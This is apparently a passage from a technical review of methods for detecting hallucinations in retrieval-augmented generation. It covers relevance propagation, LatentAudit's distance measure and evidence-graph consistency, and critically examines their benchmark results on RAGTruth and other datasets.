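Hu and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score for a generated word and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. They combine these word-level results to link each fragment of the answer to the parts of the passages, and of the answer so far, that contributed most to it. A small language model then uses these linked sources to classify each fragment as hallucinated or not. The detector flags the whole answer if the share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a chosen limit.

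Hallucinated fragments tended to depend more on what the model had already written and less on the retrieved passages. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model was treating these fragments as text that connects other statements, when they should have carried information from the source.

On RAGTruth, the detector had an F1 of 76.6% for Llama-2-7B's answers and 81.8% for Llama-2-13B's, about 3 and 6 points above the next best method. Hu and colleagues discuss the detector's threshold in terms of recall for acceptable answers, so the F1 scores may also treat acceptable answers as the positive class. If they do, a detector that labelled every Llama-2-13B answer acceptable would score 75%.

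The method also had an F1 of 82.2% on Dolly-15k for one Qwen model and 89.7% for a larger one. GPT-4 had labelled the answers in this dataset by comparing them with reference answers, so the labels partly measure closeness to a reference and are weaker evidence about faithfulness.

A good conclusion may also depend on earlier sentences in the answer. After stating that sales rose and waiting times increased, a model could draw on both sentences to write "The results were mixed." The links alone would resemble those of a hallucinated fragment. The classifier can also use the text of the linked sentences, which may prevent a false positive, but the experiments don't test such conclusions separately. Computing the links is slow because the method needs a backward calculation through the model for every generated word.

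### LatentAudit: the distance between answer and passages

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, use a much faster calculation. They average the model's internal activity over the most distinctive words in its answer, which gives a vector a. A separate embedding model converts the passages into another vector, e, which a simple fitted formula maps into the same space. The detector then calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

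D = √[(a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e)]

The matrix Σ describes how the differences usually vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they usually vary little. The detector, which can be set up with 200 labelled examples, flags an answer if D exceeds a threshold.

Four of the paper's examples use the same answer, that a therapy reduces mortality, with a threshold of about 5.4:

| Evidence | Distance | Result |
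|---|---|---|
| The therapy significantly reduced mortality | 3.2 | Passed |
| The therapy had no effect on mortality | 7.8 | Flagged |
| Patients received a placebo | 8.5 | Flagged |
| The therapy was evaluated in 100 patients | 5.9 | Flagged |

The distance doesn't distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence, since the placebo passage scores higher than the one that contradicts the answer. Yu, Xing and Han call the last flag a false positive, but the flag seems correct under the definition of faithfulness used here, because evaluating a therapy doesn't show that it works.

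On questions about medical research, LatentAudit had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B, close to the 0.948 GPT-4o had as a judge. It took 0.77 milliseconds per answer, compared with about 5.3 seconds for GPT-4o. Scores on the same questions ranged from 0.925 to 0.948 across five models.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers created the hallucinations. In the main test, they replaced the original passages with contradictory ones, so half the examples had a mismatch by design. Natural errors can be as small as a changed name in an otherwise faithful paragraph. With Llama-2-7B, an older detector called SAPLMA scored 0.878 on the medical test but 0.704 when Sun and colleagues ran it on RAGTruth, which contains natural errors. The training data also differed, so the test set may not explain the whole gap.

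A harder test included passages with only part of the evidence. On questions that require combining facts from two documents, LatentAudit separated these cases from faithful ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86, compared with about 0.99 for contradictions. Partial evidence is common in answers to open-ended questions, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to LatentAudit's performance on such questions, although they also come from cases the researchers constructed.

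### Evidence Graph Consistency: links between texts

A detector can also look for connections between texts without access to the model. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) builds a graph from the question, the retrieved passages and the sentences of the answer. It links two texts if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.4. The score rises when more of the answer's sentences link to passages, when those sentences link to more passages, and when a path connects them to the question.

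The method worked as intended on a Llama-2-13B answer that mentioned a SIM card, although none of the passages did. The graph had no links between the answer and the passages. But GPT-4's answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got the maximum score despite an unsupported instruction, because its wording closely followed the passages. Similar wording could also link "Support waiting times fell" to the passage reporting that they rose.

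Shen tested the method on 5,767 answers to questions from RAGTruth. The gap below is the average score of faithful answers minus that of hallucinated ones, so a negative gap means that hallucinated answers looked better connected:

| Model that wrote the answers | Answers with hallucinations | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 | 0.536 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 | 0.493 |
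| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 | 0.528 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 | 0.456 |

Shen concludes that the Llama models hallucinate by drifting away from the passages, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add unsupported claims in language similar to that of the passages. The keyboard example fits this explanation, but the numbers are weak evidence for it because most of the AUROCs are close to chance. If the hallucination rates in the test set matched those in the table, the test set contained only about 11 hallucinated answers from GPT-3.5 and 6 from GPT-4.

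The pattern also depends on the similarity threshold. At 0.5, the gaps for Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 become positive, and at 0.6 all six are positive. Shen defends 0.4 as the only threshold at which every model fits the expected pattern, but that pattern comes from the results at 0.4.

Reversing the score for Mistral and the GPT models raised the overall AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. However, the Llama models hallucinated much more often as a group, so a rule based only on which group wrote an answer would score about 0.64. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that the reversed score detects hallucinations well. An AUROC calculated across several models can partly reflect how well a detector identifies which model wrote an answer.

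### Detectors for closed models

ReDeEP, the internal reasoning graph and LatentAudit all need access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to customers of closed models. For example, a developer could not use ReDeEP to test whether Gemini's answers to the canary questions came from parametric leakage. Even the standard version of semantic entropy needs word probabilities. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 don't provide them, so *Why Don't You Know?* could test those two models only with methods that need only the text. It found the same decline when questions had several valid answers or were unclear.

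Discrete semantic entropy still works with a closed model, but the developer has to pay for the extra answers and wait for them. In LatentAudit's tests, SelfCheckGPT took about 28.5 seconds per query to generate and compare ten samples. Methods that read only the answer and the passages don't need extra answers. Jia and colleagues add that the model's own signals can be unreliable on recent or specialised subjects that its training barely covered.

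Yu, Xing and Han suggest having a smaller open model read the closed model's answer and monitoring the smaller model's activity instead. They don't test this, but results from Tan and colleagues provide some support for it. On self-consistent errors in science questions, a classifier using Qwen2.5-7B's own internal signals scored 0.825. A classifier using only Llama-3.1-70B's signals as it read the same answers scored 0.874, and classifiers using signals from 3-billion-parameter models scored about 0.81.

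Those questions had short reference answers and no retrieved passages, so the result concerns factual errors. A substitute model might also learn to detect unsupported claims, but its internal activity would show only how it processes the answer, not whether the closed model used the passages or relied on memory when writing it.
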